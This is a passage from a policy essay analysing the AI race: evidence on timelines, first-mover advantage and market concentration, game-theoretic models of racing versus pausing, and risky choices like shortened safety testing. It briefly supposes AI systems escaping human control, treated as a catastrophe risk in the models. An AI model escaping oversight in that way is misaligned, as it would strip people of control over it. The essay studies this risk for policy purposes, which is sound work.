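An admission by Amodei supports the view that beliefs and racing cause each other. He thinks Anthropic can raise safety standards more effectively when it is ahead, but he accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore draws its competitors into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's safety practices woefully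 inadequate.

Feedback might also explain why the company heads agreed so quickly and then did so little. Each may have been waiting for another to say publicly that they wanted to slow down, and once one did, the rest could follow within a day. Slowing down would take more trust than saying so, because a company can retract a statement more easily than it can recover a lost lead. This behavior is consistent with a race sustained by distrust, but also with leaders who never intended to slow down.

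## Are the beliefs accurate, and can they be changed?

In the summer of 2026, Dario Amodei and other company heads became more worried about the speed of AI because of what their own models were doing, not because of a critic's arguments. Argument alone will not remove a belief that follows events in this way, and the events are the real cause of the actions that belief leads to. Persuasion is more likely to work on a belief that goes beyond the evidence.

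### Is powerful AI near?

In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues cite the survey and add that many now expect AGI within a decade. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028.

The most striking new evidence is a faster fall in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, analysed figures that OpenAI had published for 13 of its models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and since February 2026 it has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

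The faster fall in loss may have a mundane explanation. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining and solved the problem around March 2026. On this account, it could then apply two years of ordinary research and a stock of unused computing power almost at once. If so, the loss should fall more slowly again when the backlog runs out. The steep part of the curve covers less than a year, which is too short to tell whether this explanation is right.

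Loss also misses part of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it leaves out what models later gain from reinforcement learning. A Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), says that two broader indexes of capability stayed on trend when OpenAI's loss did not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use the extra text they generate while working on a problem.

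Anthropic's models' scores on a capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI had probably caused much of this by speeding up research, but it had no decisive evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check METR's judgment.

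The blogger nostalgebraist interprets the same change differently in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page begun in 2024). OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's doubled about a year later. On this reading, each company sped up once, using the same technique, whereas AI that was accelerating its own development should produce repeated speed-ups, each building on the last. Epoch AI, a research group, also found that three of four capability measures accelerated around the time reasoning models appeared. Progress on the fourth, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, was steady throughout.

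These objections are mostly about whether progress will keep accelerating, but timelines could be short even if it doesn't. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the length of software tasks that AI can complete now doubles about every three and a half months, down from METR's earlier estimate of seven. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, can complete tasks about 12 hours long with a 50% success rate. Reaching tasks that take a month of work, or about 167 hours, would require another 3.8 doublings. Models would get there in about March 2027 at the faster rate and about May 2028 at the slower rate.

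Errors in measuring the starting point matter less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human completion times could move the measured lengths by a factor of 2.3 either way. At the faster rate, that would shift the date by only about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. However, METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, an untested source of bias that could distort the doubling time too.

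Finishing half of a set of month-long software tasks is still far from doing most work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. But anyone trying to persuade an AI executive that AGI is decades away now has to explain why such fast progress will stop, and a one-off catch-up in pretraining would explain only part of that progress.

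### Would being first be decisive?

Recursive self-improvement is the main reason to think that a short lead in time could become an enormous lead in capability. Suppose capability can be measured and doubles every year. A rival three months behind then has 84% of the leader's capability. If capability instead doubles every month, the same rival has 12.5%. A lead that matters little while progress is slow could therefore matter a great deal during an intelligence explosion, even if the rival stays three months behind.

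In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, a Lawfare article, Arbel and Tokson (2026) doubt that growth would stay exponential for long. They expect diminishing returns, with hardware, factories and electricity eventually limiting growth. They also think competitors would catch up soon after their own systems began to improve themselves. This argument is reasonable, but it leaves open how much the leader could do before competitors caught up.

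Their other objection is that the AI race has no finish line, because a country that builds a powerful AI system still has a competitor working on the next one. That competitor also learns from the leader. OpenAI kept the methods behind o1, its first reasoning model, secret when it released the model in September 2024, but the release showed that the approach worked. DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Anthropic has documented Chinese companies using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models and train their own models on the answers.

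Arbel and Tokson grant that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and in the lithography machines that make advanced chips. These leads depend on factories and tacit knowledge, which are harder to copy than an algorithm. This exception matters because America's main advantage in AI is in chips.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI computing power as China. Its lead in research is only a few months. More computing power lets a lab run more experiments and more AI researchers at once, though research does not speed up in proportion. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab with about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese one might do research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good.

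Suppose such a lab starts three months ahead and keeps up that speed for a year. It would do what takes its rival almost 23 months, so its lead would grow to nearly 14 months at the rival's pace. This is a better argument for a lasting advantage than the current gap between models.

But Parrack argues that its computing lead gives the United States room to slow down. It could match China's research speed with a fraction of its chips, or use twice as much computing power on research as China does, and put the rest into safety and security. If neither side's research pulled ahead, the United States could still run about nine times as many AI workers as China. He also warns that the lead is "functionally illusory" if China can steal the models, and that the labs are not on course to stop a determined state from doing so. A chip lead that lasts for years is a reason to guard the models and the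 chip supply, but it gives little reason to reach AGI a few months sooner.

The nine-to-one figure is an estimate, and it may not be the right comparison. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share of computing capacity at 77% and the Chinese share at 12%, a ratio of about six to one. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips in one lab. It judged that China could match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips, but expected runs to need millions by 2030. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* expects the crucial period to come in 2027 and 2028, while Chinese chipmakers are still behind. A later intelligence explosion would give China more time to build its own chips, so the argument for an American advantage depends partly on timelines.

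Even a huge lead would still have to become power over other countries. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, separates the claim that some AI could bring world domination from the claim that the United States could build it soon enough to justify the effort. He is unsure of the second. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and failed to impose the governments it wanted. He also mentions North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, whose few inhabitants have only stone-age technology and have driven off every attempt at contact. (As he admits, outsiders had little to gain there.)

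Arbel and Tokson similarly argue that to win permanently, the United States would have to conquer China, destroy its ability to do AI research or credibly threaten to annihilate it. Many Chinese nuclear systems are not networked, so hacking could not easily disable them. But Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who fear that AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers or build a leak-proof missile defence. Arbel and Tokson themselves call the possible strategic advantages of superintelligence enormous.

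Nobody has built a superintelligence, so experience can't settle whether the first country to do so would gain a decisive, lasting advantage. That would require rapid self-improvement, a lead that survives theft and imitation, and a way around nuclear deterrence, so it is much less certain than the belief that powerful AI is near. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* goes further and describes as hubris Washington's confidence that it could lock in a lasting lead.

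### Is one company winning the market?

The belief that AI is a winner-take-all market is easier to test, because the companies already compete. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. In Epoch AI's data, the top position changed hands four times in seven months:

| Month | Company in front | Model | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
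| November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 |
| December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.2 |
| February 2026 | Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.7 |

The gaps were smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so it would be just as fair to call the companies level. By 3 December 2026, Anthropic led on a different index, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026).

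Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind closed ones. Raschka found that the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. For the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, the gap was 177 days. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. These comparisons cover only released models, and the labs may have better ones in private.

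Open models do worse on some harder comparisons. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of eight to ten months on tests with secret questions and four to six months on public ones. Developers may have tuned open models to the public tests.

A company with a lead of only three months can still earn most of the money if customers always want the best model. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, argues that closed models stay valuable because they keep making new and more lucrative tasks possible, while open models make older tasks cheap. Mozilla found in September that the best open model scored three points below the closed leader at 60% of the price, and that either kind was good enough for tasks shorter than eight hours.

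The revenue figures also suggest that leading AI companies earn more than their rivals but don't capture the whole market. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned 63% of its and OpenAI's combined revenue. It had overtaken OpenAI within the year, which shows that a good model can earn a lot and that an established leader can quickly lose first place. Profits are even less concentrated in the company with the best model. OpenAI was making large losses, while Amazon's cloud business, which sells access to many companies' models, was very profitable.

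Arbel and Tokson note that AI products show few network effects, in which a service becomes more valuable to each user as more people join. They accept that a lasting advantage might still emerge from cost or reliability. Recursive self-improvement could also turn a competitive market into a winner-take-all one, but that is a forecast, and the 2026 sales figures do not yet support it.

### What it would cost to give them up

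Many of the people who set the pace at AI companies believe in short timelines, and they revise them. In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his forecast later because progress disappointed him, and in 2026 Amodei became more alarmed because it sped up. It is hard to find a company head who lengthened a timeline because of an essay, and Anthropic has committed so much money to computing that lengthening its timeline would be expensive.

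Competition also leads developers to withhold some of the evidence that could correct people's timelines. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to protect information that might speed up other developers. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had the same worry about publishing the company's loss figures but decided that shared safety measures were more urgent. Anthropic then published its own loss figures. More disclosure would make people's timelines more accurate, though not necessarily longer.

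Officials lose little by believing in a decisive advantage, and the belief is useful to them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that the story of an arms race limits how much regulation politicians will consider at home and reduces international efforts to vague principles. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The story gives senators a good argument against regulation and helps military contractors sell their products, so both have a reason to keep believing it.

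Events seldom refute this belief, because people can interpret them either way. Arbel and Tokson take DeepSeek's quick response to o1 to show that leads do not last. An official who already believes in the race can take the same event as proof that China is close behind and America must hurry. The Trump administration still talked about winning despite its doubts about AGI.

According to Mateusz, the belief that the United States should race for decisive advantage became prominent only in 2024, largely through Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. If two essays did so much to spread the belief, other essays might weaken it, although readers would have to give up a belief that is useful to them.

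Investors can give up their belief in a winner-take-all market more easily, because they see new sales figures every quarter and can sell their shares. Andy Jassy of Amazon already rejects the idea. Resistance will come mainly from shareholders who paid prices that only unusually large future profits could justify.

### What the public thinks

In RAND's survey of 2,000 Americans, *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10, and 37% rated it 10. People who knew more about AI thought leadership was more important, but they were no more or less worried about China leading. RAND infers that this worry comes from general attitudes to China. If so, better information about AI would do little to reduce it.

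These preferences are weaker when they conflict with safety. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most voters in an April 2026 poll wanted stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Jones (2026) reported a similar result in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, though a campaign group of artists worried about AI commissioned that poll. In June, the Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults, and 22% said American leadership was not too important or not at all important.

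None of these questions is about whether the first country to build AGI would permanently dominate the others. A person can want America to lead in AI, as in medicine or aircraft, without believing this.

### Experiments on changing minds

A small experiment with 42 people, recruited from a Telegram channel for LessWrong readers, tested whether imagining a crisis in the AI race changes how likely people think cooperation is. About half first imagined being the American president and learning that a Chinese AI system had begun to improve itself rapidly. In the scenario, China planned to give the system control of its military within weeks, and the president's advisers unanimously recommended an immediate attack. These participants decided whether to authorise the attack, then estimated the chance of four kinds of cooperation within 100 years. The others gave only the estimates.

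| Cooperation between the United States and China | Without the scenario | With the scenario |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspections of AI labs and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| A robust mutual pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
| Most AI research moved into a joint international project | 13% | 20% |

All four estimates rose, and a combined test gave a p-value of 0.040. So the scenario seems to have made people more hopeful about cooperation, although 38% of those who read it chose to attack.

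With about 21 people in each group, a few unusual answers could have produced the difference. The participants followed a channel where AI risk is a familiar subject, so they may respond differently from officials or the public. More fundamentally, the experiment measured whether people expected cooperation, not whether they supported it or still believed in a decisive advantage. The scenario combined a powerful Chinese AI with the prospect of war, so either could have changed the answers.

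GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a larger and older survey experiment, tested arguments on the American public. Some participants read that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Others read a warning from Elon Musk that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, or a similar warning from Stephen Hawking that appealed to common humanity. Everyone then said whether the country should invest more in military AI and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China.

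Only Musk's warning clearly changed anyone's views, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. The call to stay ahead had little effect. Hawking's appeal also had little effect, so it is doubtful that warnings of war work reliably. Many people saw no conflict between cooperation and military investment. Of those who wanted cooperation, 29% also wanted more military investment.

GovAI told every participant, including those who read no article, that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, so the experiment can compare messages about a race but cannot measure the effect of mentioning one at all. A better test would tell some people nothing about a race and give others accurate figures on chips, model gaps and market shares, then ask both groups directly about timelines and lasting dominance. It would need to include officials and executives, whose beliefs affect the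 race far more than the average voter's.

Based on the evidence available in 2026, the winner-take-all belief is the most doubtful of the three, and probably the easiest to change because people can keep checking it against sales figures. The belief in short timelines is hard to argue against mainly because so much of the evidence supports it, but a long slowdown in progress would weaken it. The belief in a decisive advantage is also doubtful, but it is the hardest to change because officials find it useful and no ordinary event can prove it wrong. A critic is more likely to succeed by arguing that an American lead would not bring lasting domination than by arguing that a lead is worthless or that AGI is far away.

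## Would changed beliefs make competition and each risky choice safer?

If the critics convinced leaders in Washington, Beijing and the AI companies that being first would bring them much less than they had hoped, those leaders would probably compete less hard. But they might not take fewer risks of every kind, because some risky choices come from other beliefs, and some would tempt even a developer with no rivals.

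Gan's model gives a rough idea of how far competition might fall. Its three labs put half of their computing power into making their models more capable, and their race carries a 75% risk of catastrophe (a figure from a scenario, not an estimate). If arriving early mattered half as much to a lab's chance of winning the market, the labs would cut that share to 8%, they would take 29 months instead of 18 to reach AI that surpasses human scientists, and the risk would fall to 49%. If arriving early mattered twice as much, the share would rise to 95% and the risk to 81%. Real labs, unlike those in the model, don't know what a lead is worth and have to act on what they believe, so changing that belief should change their speed in the same direction.

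### Two countries that agree about everything

The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models when two countries could hold back. Each country chooses a baseline programme or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. One country will get AGI first and receive a benefit A, while the other receives a benefit B from using AGI once it spreads. If both choose the same programme, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first falls to x. If either accelerates, each loses c because of the added danger.

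If its rival sticks to the baseline, a country that accelerates raises its chance of being first from 50% to 1 − x. That gain is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), but accelerating also lowers the country's payoff by c. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c, and in a trust dilemma, where mutual restraint is stable, if c is larger.

For example, suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 30%. The gain from accelerating is 0.2 × 8, or 1.6. If both countries put the cost at 1, both accelerate. Restraint becomes stable if they come to think that the cost is 2, or that AGI is worth only 6 to the winner, which cuts the gain to 0.8.

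But a stable outcome is not certain to occur. If the rival is going to accelerate, a country bears c whatever it does, so it does better to accelerate too, no matter how large c is.

### What shorter timelines do

To bring in timelines, Abraham and colleagues let the countries choose in every round until AGI arrives. In each round there is a probability p that it doesn't arrive, and the countries collect interim returns from ordinary AI. A country earns C if both hold back and F if it alone accelerates. If the countries cannot react to each other's past choices, mutual restraint is stable when

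((1 − p) ÷ p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

A high p means that AGI is probably far away. Abraham and colleagues conclude that a high p makes restraint easier, because the interim returns then matter more. Shorter timelines would therefore make it harder. But their inequality supports this in only one of four cases:

| | Holding back pays more until AGI arrives | Accelerating alone pays more until AGI arrives |
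| --- | --- | --- |
| First-mover gain exceeds the danger | Restraint is stable only if AGI is far off | Restraint is never stable |
| Danger exceeds the first-mover gain | Restraint is always stable | Restraint is stable only if AGI is near |

Suppose the gain is 1.6, as before, the cost is 1, and holding back yields 0.2 more per round. Restraint is then stable if p is above 75%, which means an average wait of more than four rounds. If the cost is 2 and accelerating alone yields 0.2 more per round, restraint is stable only if p is below two thirds, which means an average wait of less than three rounds. In the second case, countries accelerate for the immediate gain while AGI is distant and hold back when the danger is close.

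AI companies are probably in the right-hand column, since a better model brings in customers now. Countries may be too, though they also benefit from models built elsewhere. If so, persuading people that AGI is far away would not by itself make restraint stable.

The threat of retaliation can make restraint stable. Suppose both countries hold back on the understanding that if either accelerates, both will accelerate from then on. Suppose also that in each round, each country gets 1 if both hold back and 0.6 if both accelerate, while a lone accelerator gets 1.2. With a first-mover gain of 1.6 and a cost of 1, restraint could never last without retaliation. With retaliation, restraint is stable by the report's formula once the average wait for AGI exceeds about 1.6 rounds. Long timelines help because they leave time to punish cheating, but each country must be able to notice when the other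 cheats.

Shorter timelines usually make restraint harder, except where people already fear AGI more than they want to be first. The model assumes that both countries have the same view of the danger and the prize, which Abraham and colleagues name as a limitation. This matters because critics may well persuade only one government.

### When a pause serves both sides

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow for unequal rivals. Two states choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause, and four variables determine what is best for each:

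- the capability gap between the leader and the laggard
- the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything)
- the cost of losing control, where a cost of 1 is as bad as a safe win is good
- technological uncertainty, which makes it harder to tell who will win

Roussel and colleagues assume a 15% chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins and none if a pausing state wins. Since a state can win while pausing, the pause is more like slow, careful development than a halt. They base the 15% on expert surveys, but the surveys covered somewhat different outcomes, so the figure is a judgement.

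The model has four outcomes. In Preemption both states race, and in Safe Harmony both pause. In Trust both may race or both may pause, depending on what each expects the other to do. In Subversion the leader pauses and the laggard races.

Their formulas give the cost of losing control at which states change course. Here the smaller winner's advantage is 0.7, the two levels of uncertainty are 0.1 and 0.2, and the leader's gap is 0.2:

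| Beliefs about the race | Equal states can both pause above | Equal states always pause above | A leader pauses even alone above | Leader and laggard both pause above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winner takes everything, little uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| Winner takes everything, more uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Smaller winner's advantage, little uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 2.2 |

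In the top row, two equal states race if they put the cost below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. A smaller winner's advantage lowers all four thresholds because there is less to gain by racing. More uncertainty also lowers them because cutting corners raises a state's chance of winning by less. A state that races against an equal that pauses wins 82% of the time with little uncertainty, but 68% with more.

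Greater fear of losing control can make the leader hold back before the laggard does. If both states in the top row put the cost at 2, the leader pauses because it is still likely to win. The laggard keeps racing because the pause raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The overall risk of catastrophe still falls, from 15% to about 6%, because only a win by the laggard is now dangerous. But the leading state's president would have to accept that the other side's chance of winning triples.

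The bargain is much worse if the states are equal and only one changes its mind. Suppose one state raises its estimate of the cost from 1 to 10, while the other's stays at 1. The first pauses, the second races and wins 82% of the time, and the risk falls only from 15% to about 12%.

Roussel and colleagues think the perceived danger is rising, so a moratorium may be closer than people assume. They point to the more than 30,000 people who signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration that year, and the government AI safety institutes that followed. But most of this evidence comes from 2023 and 2024. According to Rendall and colleagues, an American cost-cutting drive in early 2025 targeted all probationary federal employees for dismissal, who included most of the government's AI staff. In 2026 company heads became more alarmed, but the White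 House did not.

People may also respond to danger less than rational states would. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players were no more careful when the maximum risk of losing everything was 90% than when it was 60%.

### Does danger deter anyone once the race has begun?

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that greater danger does not deter racers. In this model, the first state to deploy AGI takes almost everything, and a catastrophe would ruin both states, whichever of them caused it. Each state decides when to move by comparing going first with letting its rival go first. The catastrophe counts equally against both options, so making it worse lowers the value of deploying AGI without giving either state a reason to wait. Under some conditions, states deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by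 it. Tan calls this range of conditions the "suicide region", and it grows with the danger.

The same cancellation occurs in the RAND model when the rival accelerates, so the two models conflict less than they seem to. Tan explains that Abraham and colleagues study countries that have not yet committed, while Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the danger doesn't fully cancel, because a careful state may still win and avoid the catastrophe.

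Fear of AGI therefore restrains one side only if its caution makes the world safer, and not if someone else would cause the same accident anyway. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not deter racers. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, company heads called for a slowdown and two companies delayed some training by weeks. This effect was small, but larger than Tan's model predicts.

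### Six risky choices

Even if changed beliefs made the race less intense, some of the risks people associate with it could remain:

| Risky choice | Belief that does most to drive it | Would a developer without rivals do it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shortening tests | Arriving early brings much more profit or power | To some extent, to get the benefits sooner |
| Releasing a model early | Customers will go to whoever is first | Less often, since customers have nowhere else to go |
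| Leaving models poorly secured | There is no time to build better defences | Yes, if security is expensive |
| Keeping progress secret | A lead is valuable and others could copy it | Less often, though it might still hide problems |
| Handing research to AI systems | AI can speed up AI research | Yes, because it saves time and money |
| Attacking a rival's project | The rival's AI will soon be decisive or uncontrollable | No, because there is nobody to attack |

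Rivalry and beliefs about advantage most clearly affect testing. In Gan's model, three labs deciding together would accept another month of delay if it cut the accumulated hazard (roughly the chance of catastrophe, when that chance is small) by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing lab would require a cut of at least 8.3 points. If the labs were rivals but gained no advantage from arriving early, each would require at least 0.75 points, because a lab bears only a third of the danger it creates. A month of tests that cut the hazard by 2 points would therefore go ahead if the labs lost their beliefs about advantage, even if they remained rivals. Tests that cut it by only half a point would still need a joint decision.

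A lone developer would also cut some tests, as the 22% risk that the lone firm accepted in *Racing to Ruin* suggests.

Early release depends more on customers. A company that delays a release by three months loses three months of income, and if it has rivals, it may lose customers too. If companies stopped believing in a winner-take-all market, they would have less reason to hurry a release. But belief in a decisive advantage can also delay release, because a company that expects its best model to speed up its own research may prefer to keep it in-house, where rivals can't study it. Outsiders would then see fewer premature releases but know less about the most dangerous models.

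Security is the clearest case in which weakening a belief could make things worse. A company that thinks its lead will decide the future has a strong reason to guard its models. If it decided that its lead hardly mattered, it might spend less on guarding them, even though a stolen model could still help someone attack a power grid. Short timelines, however, make security worse, because protecting a model from a determined state takes years. So a government that wants models to be secure might want companies to expect AGI later but still think their models are worth stealing.

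Secrecy should decline as belief in the advantage of leading weakens. Rendall and colleagues argue that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks and for the two superpowers to work together on safety. In Gan's model, labs that published every capability finding immediately would slow to the pace they would choose if they decided together, because none of them could get ahead. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Publishing methods and leaving a model unprotected are also separate choices, so a lab could do less of both.

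Even a developer with no rivals would want to hand research to AI systems, so that its experiments could run overnight without staff. It can already see the savings, so doubts about AGI would not stop it. Rivalry mainly affects how long a company waits before trusting a new model with this work. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project that would allow only models nine months behind the frontier to be used for AI research. Anthropic voluntarily waits 14 days. A company that believes in recursive self-improvement and has a rival three months behind would find it very hard to wait nine months on its own.

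A preventive attack requires a rival, and usually a belief that the rival's AI will soon be decisive. Rendall and colleagues doubt that harmless-looking research would start a war, but they think an attack would be much more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion. They note that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. Doubts about decisive advantage would make such an attack less likely, but fear of losing control of AI would not. A state that thought a rival's project might kill everyone would have a reason to strike even if it did not want to lead.

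Short timelines can also lead people to abandon safety research that would take too long. Someone who expects AGI in two years has little reason to start a five-year project. But a developer without rivals partly decides when AGI arrives, and could delay it until the project is finished. Outside researchers can't delay it, and neither can a company whose rivals would carry on. Short timelines therefore discourage long safety projects mostly when combined with rivalry, or with a belief that nobody can slow the technology down.

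### Side effects

A warning that advanced AI is near gives governments a reason to prepare and competitors a reason to hurry. Which effect is stronger depends on what else the audience believes. Someone who fears losing control of AI more than losing the race may hold back, while someone who mostly wants to win will speed up. In 2026, Amodei and Trump drew opposite conclusions from the same rapid progress.

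Warnings of catastrophe can also make people less patient. Tan cites work by Growiec and Prettner, who find that a higher existential risk leads people to discount the future more and invest less in reducing that risk. Someone who expects a 10% chance of catastrophe every year gives only a 35% chance that anyone will be around in ten years to benefit from a slow safety project. (The project might itself reduce the 10%, but one person's contribution may seem too small to count.)

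The people who take a warning seriously may be the ones who were already careful. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If only the careful projects slow down, one of the others is more likely to finish first. Few of the 72 would have the money to compete at the frontier now, but the same could happen among the handful of projects that do.

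Belief in longer timelines can bring complacency. Policymakers who dismiss superintelligence may underestimate the risk of AI escaping human control, as Rendall and colleagues point out. Complacency could undo the main benefit of long timelines in the RAND model, the time countries have to watch each other and retaliate. A government that expects AGI in 2045 has little reason to negotiate inspections today. If AGI came in 2032 instead, that government would have no inspectors and too little time to arrange inspections.

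Weakening the belief in a winner-take-all market could also keep more companies in the race. A lab in third place may give up if it thinks the winner will get everything, but continue if it expects third place to be reasonably profitable. In Gan's model, risk rises from 53% with two labs to 75% with three and 81% with four. Risk falls from 75% to 49% when arriving early matters less, but Gan holds the number of labs fixed, so this result leaves out the effect of more labs staying in the race.

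### Letting rivals see each other's progress

Some measures could slow a race without changing anyone's beliefs about the technology. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* when two profit-seeking firms would keep to a safe pace on their own. Unlike in their earlier model, each firm can speed up, slow down or pause whenever it likes. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the leading firm stays at or below the level that safety research has reached. If it goes further, both firms risk losing their profits for good.

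For example, suppose a firm's own progress at top speed adds 2 to its profit growth, its rival's progress at top speed subtracts 1, and safety research advances at half of top speed. A firm that slows to the pace of safety research alone gives up 1 of profit growth. If both firms slow to that pace, each gives up only 0.5, because it also loses less to its rival.

With a constant hazard, these two numbers separate three outcomes. Below 0.5, the firms race, because they would lose more from even a joint slowdown than from the danger. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and keeping to the safe pace are equilibria. Above 1, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium if each firm sees the other's progress immediately, because a firm gains by keeping to the safe pace for a while even if its rival never slows down.

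Faster safety research lowers both thresholds. If the research advanced at 90% of top speed, the thresholds would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because a firm would lose very little by waiting for it. Two firms facing a hazard of 0.3 would then have good reason to slow down, even though neither had changed its view of the danger or the prize.

Firms may not see each other's progress at once, since a lab can use a model internally for months before releasing it. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead during that delay, and the lead remains after its rival finds out and starts racing. With a discount rate of 3, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give the longest delay at which the safe pace can survive:

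| Hazard | Longest delay, as a share of the average time a race would last before disaster |
| --- | --- |
| 0.4 | The firms race however short the delay |
| 0.6 | 5% |
| 0.75 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 55% |
| 1 or more | Any delay |

If a race would last five years on average, firms must learn of each other's progress within about a year for restraint to be possible at a hazard of 0.75, and within about three months at 0.6. With any delay, joint racing also remains an equilibrium, so faster observation does not guarantee restraint.

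As the top row shows, if firms think the danger is slight, showing each other everything will not slow them down. Transparency therefore works best when firms believe fairly strongly in the danger, though more of one can partly make up for less of the other.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to internal models, such as METR's staff at Anthropic, could shorten the delay. This would work only if the evaluators told rivals something useful, which they may be unable to do without revealing commercial secrets. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that a lab publish its decisions about pace and name the people who can make them, which it could do without an agreement.

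Openness also helped in *Racing to Ruin*, where Fudenberg and Koh found that slow news and distrust could keep a race going. But openness between states calls for some caution, because a report that reassures a rival company could alarm a rival government and lead it to attack preventively.

### Changing the payoffs and the rules

Tan recommends changing developers' incentives. If the law made whoever deployed unsafe AGI liable for the harm to everyone, the danger would count against going first, because a state or company would bear the penalty only if it did so. No court could collect after human extinction, so the threat of liability would have to deter developers beforehand, and no court has that power over a superpower. Sharing the winner's prize would also reduce the reason to go first. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) builds on Tan's model by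 proposing a voluntary fund, financed from the proceeds of the race, to speed up safety research. Such schemes reduce the actual reward for being first, so they could influence people who firmly believe in that reward, provided those people trust the winner to pay.

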